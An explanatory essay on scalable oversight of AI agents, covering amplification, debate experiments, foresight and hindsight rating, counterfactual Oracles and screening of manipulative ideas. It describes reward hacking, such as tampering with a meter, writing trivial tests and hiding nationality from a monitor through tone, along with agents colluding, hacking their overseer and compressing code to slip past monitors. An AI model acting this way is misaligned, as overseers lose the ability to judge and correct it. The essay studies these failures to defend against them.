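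The most general objection is that people resist most persuasion. One commenter observed that companies and other groups already put far more effort into persuasion than our ancestors ever faced, and people still don't ruin themselves in ways that threaten humanity. The commenter put the chance of an existentially bad outcome from such ideas at perhaps 10% if people have trustworthy AI advisers. Kulveit replied that an AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasion. He said the philosopher Will MacAskill had helped create a set of ideas that led many people to give money and devote their careers to unselfish causes, and that advanced AI systems should be at least as good at this as MacAskill is.

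The fast will spread through a city even if 94% of listeners reject it, so general resistance protects people less than it seems to. Another commenter pointed out that people are safer when they can see that an idea has hurt those who adopted it, because they then stop adopting it. But the fast's harm is hard to see, since someone who knows five people who have tried it has only about a 1% chance of knowing one who became seriously ill.

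## Helping the overseer judge better, and choosing when to judge

Arthur's choices favour plans that Hugh overrates, so it would help if Hugh judged plans more accurately. Assistants can explain a plan to him, and a rival agent can point out its faults. His ratings also depend on when he gives them. A plan that impresses him at first may look foolish once he sees its results, but by then Arthur may have influenced what he sees.

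### Assistants that train their successors

Amplification means giving Hugh AI assistants so that the team can judge more than he could alone. It runs as a loop:

1. Hugh and his present assistants rate the proposals of a new, slightly more capable agent.
2. Training on those ratings pushes the new agent towards proposals that the team approves.
3. Copies of the new agent join the team, which then trains a slightly more capable agent still.

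In the earlier example, Hugh couldn't follow the argument for the particle accelerator. With amplification, one assistant could check the magnet design, another could check the cooling, and Hugh could judge their explanations.

Christiano's main protection against manipulation in *Concrete approval-directed agents* is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last. Hugh's team has already dealt with many "very-slightly-less-powerful" agents before it meets a new one, and it can consult others about as capable as the new one. Together, Hugh and his assistants only have to stay slightly ahead of the newest agent.

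For this to work, agents have to be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. Christiano doubts this will be easy. A system that learns to fly a drone by trial and error may find the right motor commands without being able to say why they are right. Training it on the quality of its explanations instead would be much harder.

The team also has to withstand attempts to corrupt its judgement. Christiano separates attacks it can recover from, such as a lie that another agent can rebut, from attacks it can't, such as a threat to Hugh or a break-in that makes his computer register approval. Hugh can learn which tricks work by running the procedure and guard against them next time, but only if he can recover from them the first time.

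Errors can also pass from one round to the next. Suppose each new agent has a 5% chance of learning a serious fault that the current team can't detect and every later team inherits. The chance of avoiding such a fault for ten rounds is about 60%. If Hugh halves the size of each step and this halves the risk, he needs 20 rounds at 2.5% each, and the chance is still about 60%. It rises to 78% if halving the step cuts the risk to a quarter. Smaller steps therefore protect Hugh only if they make oversight so much easier that the risk per step falls by a larger proportion than the step size. When Christiano wrote the essay, he knew of no research on this kind of bootstrapping.

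Assistants help most when they can break a hard judgement into easy ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some of those smaller judgements remain hard. For example, to decide whether the next agent is scheming, someone may have to judge how much an experiment on a different model reveals about that agent. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment.

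The paper still describes the method as useful as long as people judge each piece more reliably than the whole. That condition is not enough when a single error spoils the result. Suppose Hugh would judge the whole question correctly 70% of the time. If he splits it into 12 pieces and judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, he gets all 12 right only 54% of the time.

### A second agent that may object

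When the second agent in Christiano's scheme challenges a proposal, the operator gives the proposer +1 for a good proposal and −1 for a bad one. The challenger gets +1 if the operator thinks the challenge was appropriate, −1 if not, and 0 if it stays silent.

A challenger could have helped in two of the earlier cases. It would have a reason to mention that someone could turn the garage generator into a bomb, so Wentworth's user wouldn't need to think to ask. It could also point out that the currency plan put two transactions into one step. It would help less with the diamond, because it could claim that the camera might be showing a photograph even when the footage was real, and Hugh couldn't check.

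The payoffs determine which faults the challenger mentions. If it expects to win a challenge with probability $p$, its average payoff is

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

so it speaks up only when $p$ is above one half. If the operator counts a challenge as appropriate only when the fault proves real, a challenger that sees a 20% chance of disaster stays silent. Raising the reward for a good challenge to +9 would lower the threshold to 10%, but the operator would then have to deal with more false alarms.

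Reviews can also lead to more reviews, because the assistants that help with a review follow the same procedure and a challenger can object to anything they do. If a review uses ten assistants' answers and challengers object to 5% of them, each review leads to half of another on average, for an expected total of two, including the first. If they object to 10%, each review leads to one more on average, and the expected total has no limit. Since the operator scores every challenge, this could take a lot of human time.

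The two agents' interests aren't strictly opposed, because both earn +1 if the operator thinks the proposal was good and the challenge was still worth making. If the agents found a reliable way to create this impression, both would do well, whatever the proposal was.

Christiano found a related problem in an earlier version of the scheme, which passed each agent's output through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. He removed the filter because the smarter agents might implicitly communicate with it, and then its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing. He called this a possible "bad omen of surprises to come". His reasoning also applies to assistants that read one another's work, so adding more of them doesn't necessarily add independent checks.

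### Debates before human judges

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge questions it. Consultancy is closer to Hugh's usual position, since he hears only Arthur's case for a plan.

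Early experiments used people in every role. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes debates in which members of New York University's debating team argued about long stories that the judges could see only in excerpts. By the later stages, judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time, roughly ten percentage points more often than with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancy sessions.

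Even after several months of practice, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman worried that people might have blind spots that training can't remove. He also noted that debate fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

Later experiments with AI debaters and members of the public have found lower accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that home-made masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and could cite scientific sources.

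Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half to start with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. A much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides in three short turns each.

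| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point gain in the 2026 experiment is less impressive than it looks, because each question had two possible answers and guessing would be right half the time. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, which could account for slightly more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

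The smaller gain in the COVID-19 experiment is better evidence that debate helps, because guessing would have lowered accuracy there. People with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but for sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

An overseer could also act only on confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements that people held with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgements remained. Hugh would have to send most proposals back undecided and would still confidently approve some bad ones.

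Combining several people's independent verdicts after a debate gave the highest accuracy in the experiment. Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This fits the earlier point that nine overseers protect Hugh only if the other eight don't follow the first.

### When the persuasive side wins

In consultancy, a single persuasive consultant can talk a judge out of a correct answer. When consultants in the COVID-19 experiment argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, only 49.3% of the judges still gave the right answer at the end. Consultants who argued for the truth to judges who had started out wrong succeeded in 74.7% of sessions.

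Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they defended the right answer, but not by enough to offset how often they defended a wrong one. Judges were right more often than wrong to begin with, so a consultant who disagreed with them was more often than not defending a wrong answer. In the 223 sessions where consultant and judge disagreed, about 71 judges gave up a right answer and about 62 gave up a wrong one.

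Hearing the other side prevented much of this damage. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. So Hugh shouldn't rate Arthur's most persuasive case for a plan without hearing the best case against it.

Using a weaker AI model as the judge would make debates much cheaper, but the results are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

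They also gave some AI judges a false general belief and had them discuss each debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. In panels of three different models, the pattern reversed, with lone judges abandoning right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong answers 25.8% of the time.

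Carro and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers may have been more persuasive in the identical panels, or that the judges may have held the false beliefs more firmly. The judges were AIs, so the result doesn't show that people would behave the same way. But it suggests that Hugh should avoid choosing assistants that are all copies of one model.

None of the AI debaters in the experiments with human judges had trained against those judges. Arthur's training would reward whatever persuades Hugh, so these results may overstate how well debate would protect him. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

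*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In its debates, one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues say their experiment was the first to show that training through debate leads to less gaming of the reward than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. We don't yet know whether the same holds when people are the judges.

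### One task rated before and after

Even with better arguments, Hugh can't see what will happen, so he may prefer to wait for the results before judging. Suppose he asks Arthur to cut a greenhouse's electricity use. Arthur can seal the gaps around the windows, adopt a heating schedule that sounds clever but saves nothing, or alter the meter to show half the real use.

| Arthur's action | Real saving | Hugh's rating beforehand | Hugh's rating after reading the meter |
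|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the gaps | 20% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Adopt the clever schedule | None | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Alter the meter | None | 0.05 | 1.00 |

If Hugh rates actions before Arthur takes them, Arthur adopts the schedule. This foresight approval rules out altering the meter, provided that Arthur describes the action honestly, but it doesn't let Hugh detect a plan that only sounds good. If Hugh rates actions afterwards, the schedule's failure is obvious, but Arthur alters the meter. Neither kind of rating leads Arthur to seal the gaps.

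Hugh could rate the results from the electricity company's records, which Arthur can't reach. Sealing the gaps would then earn the highest hindsight rating. Hugh could also have Arthur compare the options by the lower of each one's two ratings, the one given beforehand and the one given in hindsight. That lower rating is 0.60 for sealing the gaps, 0.20 for the schedule and 0.05 for the meter. But if Arthur knew of an excellent repair that sounded absurd, Hugh would give it a low rating beforehand and never see its results.

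### Rewarding each step by its expected usefulness

A trick is harder to recognise when Arthur spreads it over several steps. On Monday, it might ask for access to the meter to take readings more often, and Hugh would see no harm in that. On Tuesday, it could use that access to alter the meter and get a high score. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards Monday's request for making that score possible, whereas the one-step training proposed by Farquhar and colleagues rewards the request only for how useful it seems to Hugh.

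Besides the grid world described earlier, they tested the method on two tasks with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. One-step training on the same rewards produced lower recorded scores but better programs, as measured by tests the model hadn't seen.

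In the other task, the model reviewed made-up loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time, so the model could raise its score by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text.

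Ordinary training taught the model to do this through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote more doubtfully about an identical applicant labelled English. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality had been driving its decisions. One-step training produced a model whose decisions didn't depend on nationality and which scored about as well as possible without using it.

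The method doesn't stop a trick that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and using other methods such as debate to catch individual bad actions. For very capable agents, the steps might have to be extremely short.

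They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025, because developers could still notice and correct most tricks. They were more worried about training an agent to satisfy a monitor. If the monitor scans outgoing files for malicious code, an agent with ordinary training may learn to compress the code so that the monitor misses it. Training against a weak monitor can therefore make bad behaviour harder to find.

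In the grid world, the researchers computed the agent's ratings from the behaviour they wanted, using a formula that a real overseer does not have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced these perfect ratings with estimates from two trained predictors, one for intended behaviour and one for cheating.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
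| One-step, perfect ratings | 0% | 99.9% |
| One-step, best run with learned ratings | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned ratings may not be what prevented cheating, because an agent that rarely does anything useful has few chances to cheat. The new runs also lasted no more than about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. More training might make the agent useful or bring the cheating back.

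### Ratings informed by simulated results

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", takes the opposite approach. An AI adviser talks to a user, the user makes a decision, and a second model simulates what happens next. The evaluator sees the simulated result before rating the advice.

Their argument compares two ways of valuing the same conversation:

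$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[\,EU(s,z)\,\right] \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[\,EU(s,z)\,\right]$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $s$ is the true state of the world. $EU(s,z)$ is the value the user can expect from acting in that state of mind if the world is in state $s$. The only difference between $V_{\text{before}}$ and $V_{\text{after}}$ is that $V_{\text{before}}$ uses the user's beliefs $b$ about the world, which the adviser can influence, while $V_{\text{after}}$ uses the simulator's beliefs $P_W$, which the adviser can't influence if the simulator never sees the conversation.

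Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and nothing 0. If the adviser falsely recommends a set and the shopper is 90% sure that it has 8K resolution, buying it seems worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Using a simulator's estimate of 5% instead, the purchase is worth $0.05 - 0.95 = -0.9$. Honest advice leads the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0 under both estimates. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than honest advice before the result, but a lower one afterwards.

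Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, using a larger Llama model to simulate both the users and the results of following the advice. When the simulated users rated the shopping advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. Both rose when the users rated the advice after seeing its simulated results.

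They then tested two shopping advisers on 200 people. Each participant looked for a product that met a given requirement, decided whether to buy, and rated the adviser. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the adviser again.

| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
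| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two advisers' first ratings were almost identical even though one adviser was much worse, so collecting more of them from these people wouldn't have revealed the difference. The hindsight adviser also improved on several standard tests of truthfulness and other behaviour unrelated to shopping. On one measure of accuracy, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the model before training and 0.43 for the adviser trained on immediate ratings.

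Shopping is an easy case for hindsight, however, because the buyers had one clear requirement and learned straight away whether the product met it. As with the accelerator, they would have missed any harm that showed up later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated chains of events over longer periods.

They also argue that errors in the simulator give the adviser no incentive to mislead, since the adviser's words can't change those errors. But training can still favour advice that leads people to make decisions the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain brand never breaks, an adviser that recommends the brand will get high ratings without having caused the error. Arthur selects for errors in the same way when he picks the plan Hugh rates highest.

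### How much of the outcome to show

Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses flattery, which needs only one step, but think that showing evaluators the results will bring back tricks that take several steps. Their evidence comes from a version of the loan experiment in which they passed the rewritten application to a separate model that never changed during training, and rated that model's decision instead of the application. The model rewriting the applications again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the second model's decisions followed those hints.

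The two results are compatible. The shopping adviser could change what a user believed, but not the product or the simulator's report on it. But the loan model wrote the text that the result depended on. Judging in hindsight is therefore safest when the system being trained can't influence the evidence the evaluator will see.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a situation of this kind. It trains a model to predict events that have already happened, giving it only the information available on the prediction date. The model can't tamper with the outcome because the event is over. This method can't train Arthur when Arthur's own actions help determine what happens.

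Farquhar and colleagues list a range of options between pure foresight and full hindsight, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. Hugh imagines finishing the task himself and rates whether Arthur's action would help him.
2. Hugh predicts how useful the action will be if Arthur carries on from there.
3. Hugh asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. Hugh finishes the task in a simulator and rates the action by the result.
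5. Arthur finishes the task in a simulator, and Hugh rates the result.
6. Arthur finishes the task in the real world, and Hugh rates the result.

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. It lets Arthur use plans that Hugh couldn't have carried out, as long as Hugh can see why each step helps. The third option allows even more plans, but Hugh then has to trust the predictor. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, without telling Hugh that the model was cheating. The sixth option is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

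Even at the safe end, foresight depends partly on hindsight, because people base their predictions on past results. Hugh may approve an action in advance because he mistook an earlier failure for a success, as with the commands that hid errors. To prevent this, he would have to understand why an action worked before counting it as a success.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Cost |
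|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Plans too complicated for Hugh to judge alone | Faults that the whole team misses and passes on | Agents have to learn to explain their choices |
| A challenger | Faults that Hugh would recognise but didn't look for | Objections that he can't check, and cooperation between the two agents | False alarms and reviews that lead to more reviews |
| Debate | One-sided persuasion | Judges' blind spots, and truths too complex to argue briefly | Two advocates for each question, and many undecided cases |
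| Separate votes after a debate | Mistakes by individual judges | Mistakes that most judges share | Several judges for each question |
| Foresight approval of each step | Tricks spread over several steps | Single actions that only look good | Loss of good strategies that Hugh can't foresee |
| Hindsight ratings | Plans that sound good but fail | Tampering with the results, and harm that the results don't show | Waiting for real results or building a reliable simulator |

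## Limiting what reaches the overseer and how far approved content spreads

Assistants, debates and hindsight ratings help only if Hugh eventually recognises what is wrong with a proposal. Engineers can also protect him in ways that don't depend on this. They can limit what Arthur shows him, remove Arthur's reward for influencing him, check ideas before he reads them, or slow the spread of ideas he has approved.

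### Small choices

Arthur can mislead Hugh in far more ways with a long text than with a short answer. This table shows how many messages are possible if each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000.

| What Arthur can send | Possible messages |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 |
| One item from a list of 32 | 32 |
| Two words | $10^8$ |
| Seven words | $10^{28}$ |
| 200 words | $10^{800}$ |

Suppose one message in a billion would badly distort Hugh's judgement. A list of 32 answers would then have about a 1 in 30 million chance of containing such a message, while about $10^{19}$ of the possible seven-word messages would distort his judgement. These figures are rough, because most long strings of words are gibberish. But longer messages also have room for an argument, and 200 words were enough to shift British adults' opinions by about 7 points in the 2025 persuasion experiments.

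For this reason, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes restricting an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, to short answers. This low-bandwidth Oracle picks its answer from a list that people have checked in advance. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no.

Hugh could use Arthur this way to decide what to do about the factory's old well. He writes down three options: close the well, test the water, or do nothing. Arthur picks the test, and the laboratory's results change Hugh's mind. However, Arthur can't suggest anything Hugh left off the list, such as filtering the water.

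A one-word answer persuades people of little, but a wrong "yes" can kill people if the question was whether a bridge is safe. Giving an answer can also make it true. Suppose Hugh asks the Oracle which of two companies' shares will rise more. If the Oracle said nothing, Alder would rise 5% and Birch 3%, but naming a company adds 4 percentage points to its rise. The Oracle would therefore be right whichever company it named. To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it.

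Short answers can also be harmful in combination. Suppose engineers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 possibilities, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two Oracles for half of the answer each. If nobody can check one half without the other, each Oracle could supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that Hugh check and reward the first answer before he asks for the second.

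Christiano suggested a similar limit on Arthur's actions, making each one too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. He conceded that the danger returns if Hugh uses Arthur to evaluate whole plans, though he thought it would then be easier to handle because Hugh could watch a plan unfold and take other precautions. But the tampering with the greenhouse meter began with a harmless-looking request for access, so small steps help only if Hugh can tell where they are leading.

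### Judges who see only fragments

Christiano has also proposed dividing Hugh's work among many judges, so that none of them sees enough to be corrupted. He calls a series of messages an attack if it makes a person stop cooperating honestly. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all fall for the same clever argument.

William Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* why large teams make this worse. If each judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted, a team of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one corrupted judge. If judges can send one another anything, a corrupted judge can pass the attack to the rest.

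In Christiano's scheme, a judge might receive the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", where each letter stands for something that other judges have read. His example is a judge who fails on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". One judge could see "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire". A fourth would learn only that somebody isn't doing activity [z]. Together they could work out what a sentence containing the phrase means without any of them reading the whole phrase.

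Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* measures the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the chance that a well-meaning person picking questions at random would come up with $Q$. Common questions are simple and strange ones are complex. The scheme is secure if judges can keep splitting questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. If a question splits into 16 pieces, each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. Someone who saw one piece would then have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole question. Christiano was sure that a better definition of complexity would replace this one.

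He estimated that one person could try about 200,000 questions a year at 30 seconds each, and that ten people deliberately looking for weaknesses could test the equivalent of 100 million ($10^8$) random questions. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that $10^8$ questions would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of $10^{30}$, but he didn't know where between them attacks would begin.

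Saunders calculates that $10^8$ possibilities correspond to about ten words of typical English, and $10^{30}$ to about 38. (Ordinary English is so predictable that ten words of it offer about as much choice as two words picked freely from the vocabulary of 10,000.) A judge who reads a full paragraph is therefore outside the range that Christiano considered safe. Arthur needs only one attack, and even if testers tried 100 million random questions without finding any, a set of that size could plausibly still contain about three.

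The judges can no longer do anything that requires seeing the whole. Wei Dai gives the example of translation. A French speaker who reads "Il a posé un lapin à sa sœur" knows that a man didn't turn up to meet his sister. Judges who see one word each will report that he put down a rabbit. Christiano accepts that if the work is split finely enough, the judges as a group may not know French at all and can only recommend consulting a dictionary.

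Saunders thinks limiting judges to fragments changes the whole project. People know many things they can't put into words, and judges who see only fragments can't use that knowledge. Since a judge sees only a limited set of messages, engineers could in principle write down his answer to each one and replace him with the resulting table, though at Christiano's pace one person would need about 500 years to write 100 million answers. So anyone who doubts that a team of these tables could do a task should also doubt that the judges could.

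Christiano has some informal evidence that fragments can be enough. In a game he played, two debaters argued about what an image showed, and the judge could look at only one pixel they disagreed about. One debater might say the image shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then defend this by describing the angle between two lines. Christiano believes an honest debater can win quite easily. But he had played only three rounds, and recognising a cat is much easier than judging a fusion generator.

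Parts that are harmless separately can also combine into something harmful. "What does the user want?" and "Which action best achieves that?" are both reasonable, but a team that asks one after the other has built a goal-directed agent with an approximate idea of the user's goals. Similarly, if each judge saw one component of the garage generator, perhaps nobody would see enough of the design to think of a bomb. Christiano said in a note he later added to his proposal that this way of splitting up questions can't work on its own.

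### Answers that earn rewards only when nobody reads them

A reader asked Christiano about an argument that would convert Hugh to an alien set of values and make him approve of Arthur. Christiano answered by comparing two actions, doing nothing and hacking Hugh. Suppose Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.9 and the hack 0.1, but a hacked Hugh would rate doing nothing 0 and the hack 1. An agent that seeks the highest rating it can cause will hack him. If Arthur thinks there is a probability $p$ that Hugh will be hacked, it compares

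$$0.9(1-p) \quad \text{with} \quad 0.1(1-p) + p$$

for doing nothing and for the hack respectively. The hack wins if $p$ is above about 0.44. Arthur may therefore hack Hugh because it already expects to, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling. Christiano's remedy is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if Arthur didn't take the action. Doing nothing then wins by 0.9 to 0.1, whatever Arthur expects.

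Armstrong and O'Rourke built an Oracle on a similar principle. Hugh asks it to predict a number $F$, such as a company's profit, and it commits to an answer $o$. A random draw then decides what happens:

1. Occasionally, the system erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic scorer waits for the true figure and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.
2. The rest of the time, the Oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then does Hugh read the answer.

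The reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. The Oracle maximises its average reward by answering $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average value it expects $F$ to have if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by influencing Hugh, because it is never paid when he reads what it wrote. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by drawing a diagram of causes, in which nothing in the world where people read the answer affects the reward.

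Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company made 7.8. A predictor trained on answers that people read could get a perfect score by predicting 10.5, since the profit would then be 10.5. Their network was trained on answers that nobody read, and it learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody read the answers, but not when people did.

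That error is acceptable if Hugh wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want predictions of danger so they can prevent it. If the Oracle predicts an outbreak of food poisoning and Hugh throws out the food, the prediction was useful even though it didn't come true. The paper also describes a version in which the erasures happen only in the system's model of the world, so the system doesn't have to discard real answers.

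Arthur could be asked to predict what Hugh would decide about the well after investigating it for a week without Arthur's advice. In the erased cases, Hugh would do the investigation and the scorer would compare his decision with Arthur's prediction. Arthur would then have no reason to word its answer persuasively, which protects Hugh from manipulation. But the prediction would still include every mistake Hugh makes unaided.

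The scorer can also mark only questions whose answers eventually become known. A prediction of whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment in the erased cases. Hugh also mustn't respond to an erased answer by asking a second Oracle, because the first Oracle might then base its prediction on a world in which he reads the second one's answer. A commenter pointed out that several groups could cause the same problem if they each ran an Oracle and erased answers at different times.

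Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, disputes the inventors' conclusion that their designs are safe. He translates the Oracle into ordinary machine learning, where an erasure means that the system will learn from that case. Training might produce a system that tries to lower its recorded error instead of its real error. A system with either aim would behave the same way until it found a way to change the record. Turner also doubts that engineers could secure the scorer against a very capable system, since this is much like keeping such a system confined.

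An accurate prediction may also be harmful to read. If Hugh asks for the text of next year's most widely shared health article, the correct answer may promote the six-day fast. The Oracle can produce this text without trying to persuade anyone, because it is predicting what persuasive people will write.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a check on release that could help. Their predictor learns from a fixed collection of data and never from the effects of its answers. The data records most texts as claims somebody made, so the predictor has to explain why people say fasting cures back pain without assuming that it does. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a limit. If the chance of harm is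 0.01% when it withholds the answer and 0.3% when it releases it, the log-odds rise by about 3.4, so a system with a limit of 2 would give no prediction.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes the same design, proposes using a second copy of the predictor to judge whether revealing an answer would do harm. The second copy would not change the answer. This kind of check can include harm to people other than Hugh, which his rating leaves out.

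Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. They argue that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that pattern. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data. For example, if the data contains too little about the dangers of fasting, the check may release the article. The paper lists what the program that labels the texts has to do, but doesn't supply one. The case for this design is so far theoretical, and there is little evidence for the counterfactual Oracle beyond the experiment with 26 imaginary companies.

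### Screening ideas before people read them

Neyman's most detailed suggestion for avoiding traps, in *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, is to have a future AI simulate someone reading an idea and check how they became convinced. The AI would pass the idea if the simulated reader followed an argument that seemed sound to them, but flag it before any real person read it if it triggered some quirk of the brain. The suggestion is modelled on the test for a tampered camera, which involves looking inside a network for an unusual cause of a good result. Here the reader's brain takes the place of the network.

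Nobody can simulate a reader in that detail. Even if someone could, the test would have a weakness, because an unusual way of reaching a belief isn't necessarily a bad one. For example, the first people convinced by statistics that a treatment worked also changed their minds in an unusual way.

Neyman also suggests using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour. Bob hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, the chance of her being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so 20 right answers should convince Bob, though he still won't know what colour either ball is. Alice might similarly prove that a value system has some property without exposing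 Bob to the value system. But they would first have to state the property precisely, and nobody knows how to do that for "won't harm the people who adopt it".

Christiano expects people to rely on something like a spam filter, with AI assistants that check messages first and warn people what each one is meant to achieve. He argues that recognising manipulation takes about as much sophistication as producing it. If an attacker writes many messages and sends the one most likely to change someone's mind, an equally capable assistant can predict its effect.

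Wei Dai asked how the assistant would tell manipulation from an ordinary conversation about what is right. The attacker's AI could imitate such a conversation while steering the reader towards a conclusion the attacker chose, perhaps through a philosophical mistake that neither the reader nor the assistant can detect. The only method he could think of was for the assistant to predict what an uncompromised friend might say and flag anything outside that range.

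But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons that nobody predicted. If Dai did, his assistant might warn him that telling Christiano would make Dai more likely to be blocked. Dai concluded that moral and philosophical progress would then depend more on which changes of mind the filters predicted than on what people thought. If the filters were bad from the start, people might be unable to fix them together, because each would suspect the others of being compromised.

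Even an accurate filter would block mostly honest messages. Suppose one message in 10,000 is manipulative, and the filter blocks 95% of manipulative messages and 1% of honest ones. About 99 of every 100 blocked messages would then be honest. If the filter blocks whatever is surprising, the honest messages it blocks will include many of the new ideas.

Christiano replied that he would have the assistant look at the effects of what was said, rather than judge the speaker, and point out a false claim or a likely misunderstanding. He also hoped that people could postpone difficult moral questions until the most dangerous period was over. His approach addresses only mistakes that the assistant can explain, which leaves out the ones Dai was asking about.

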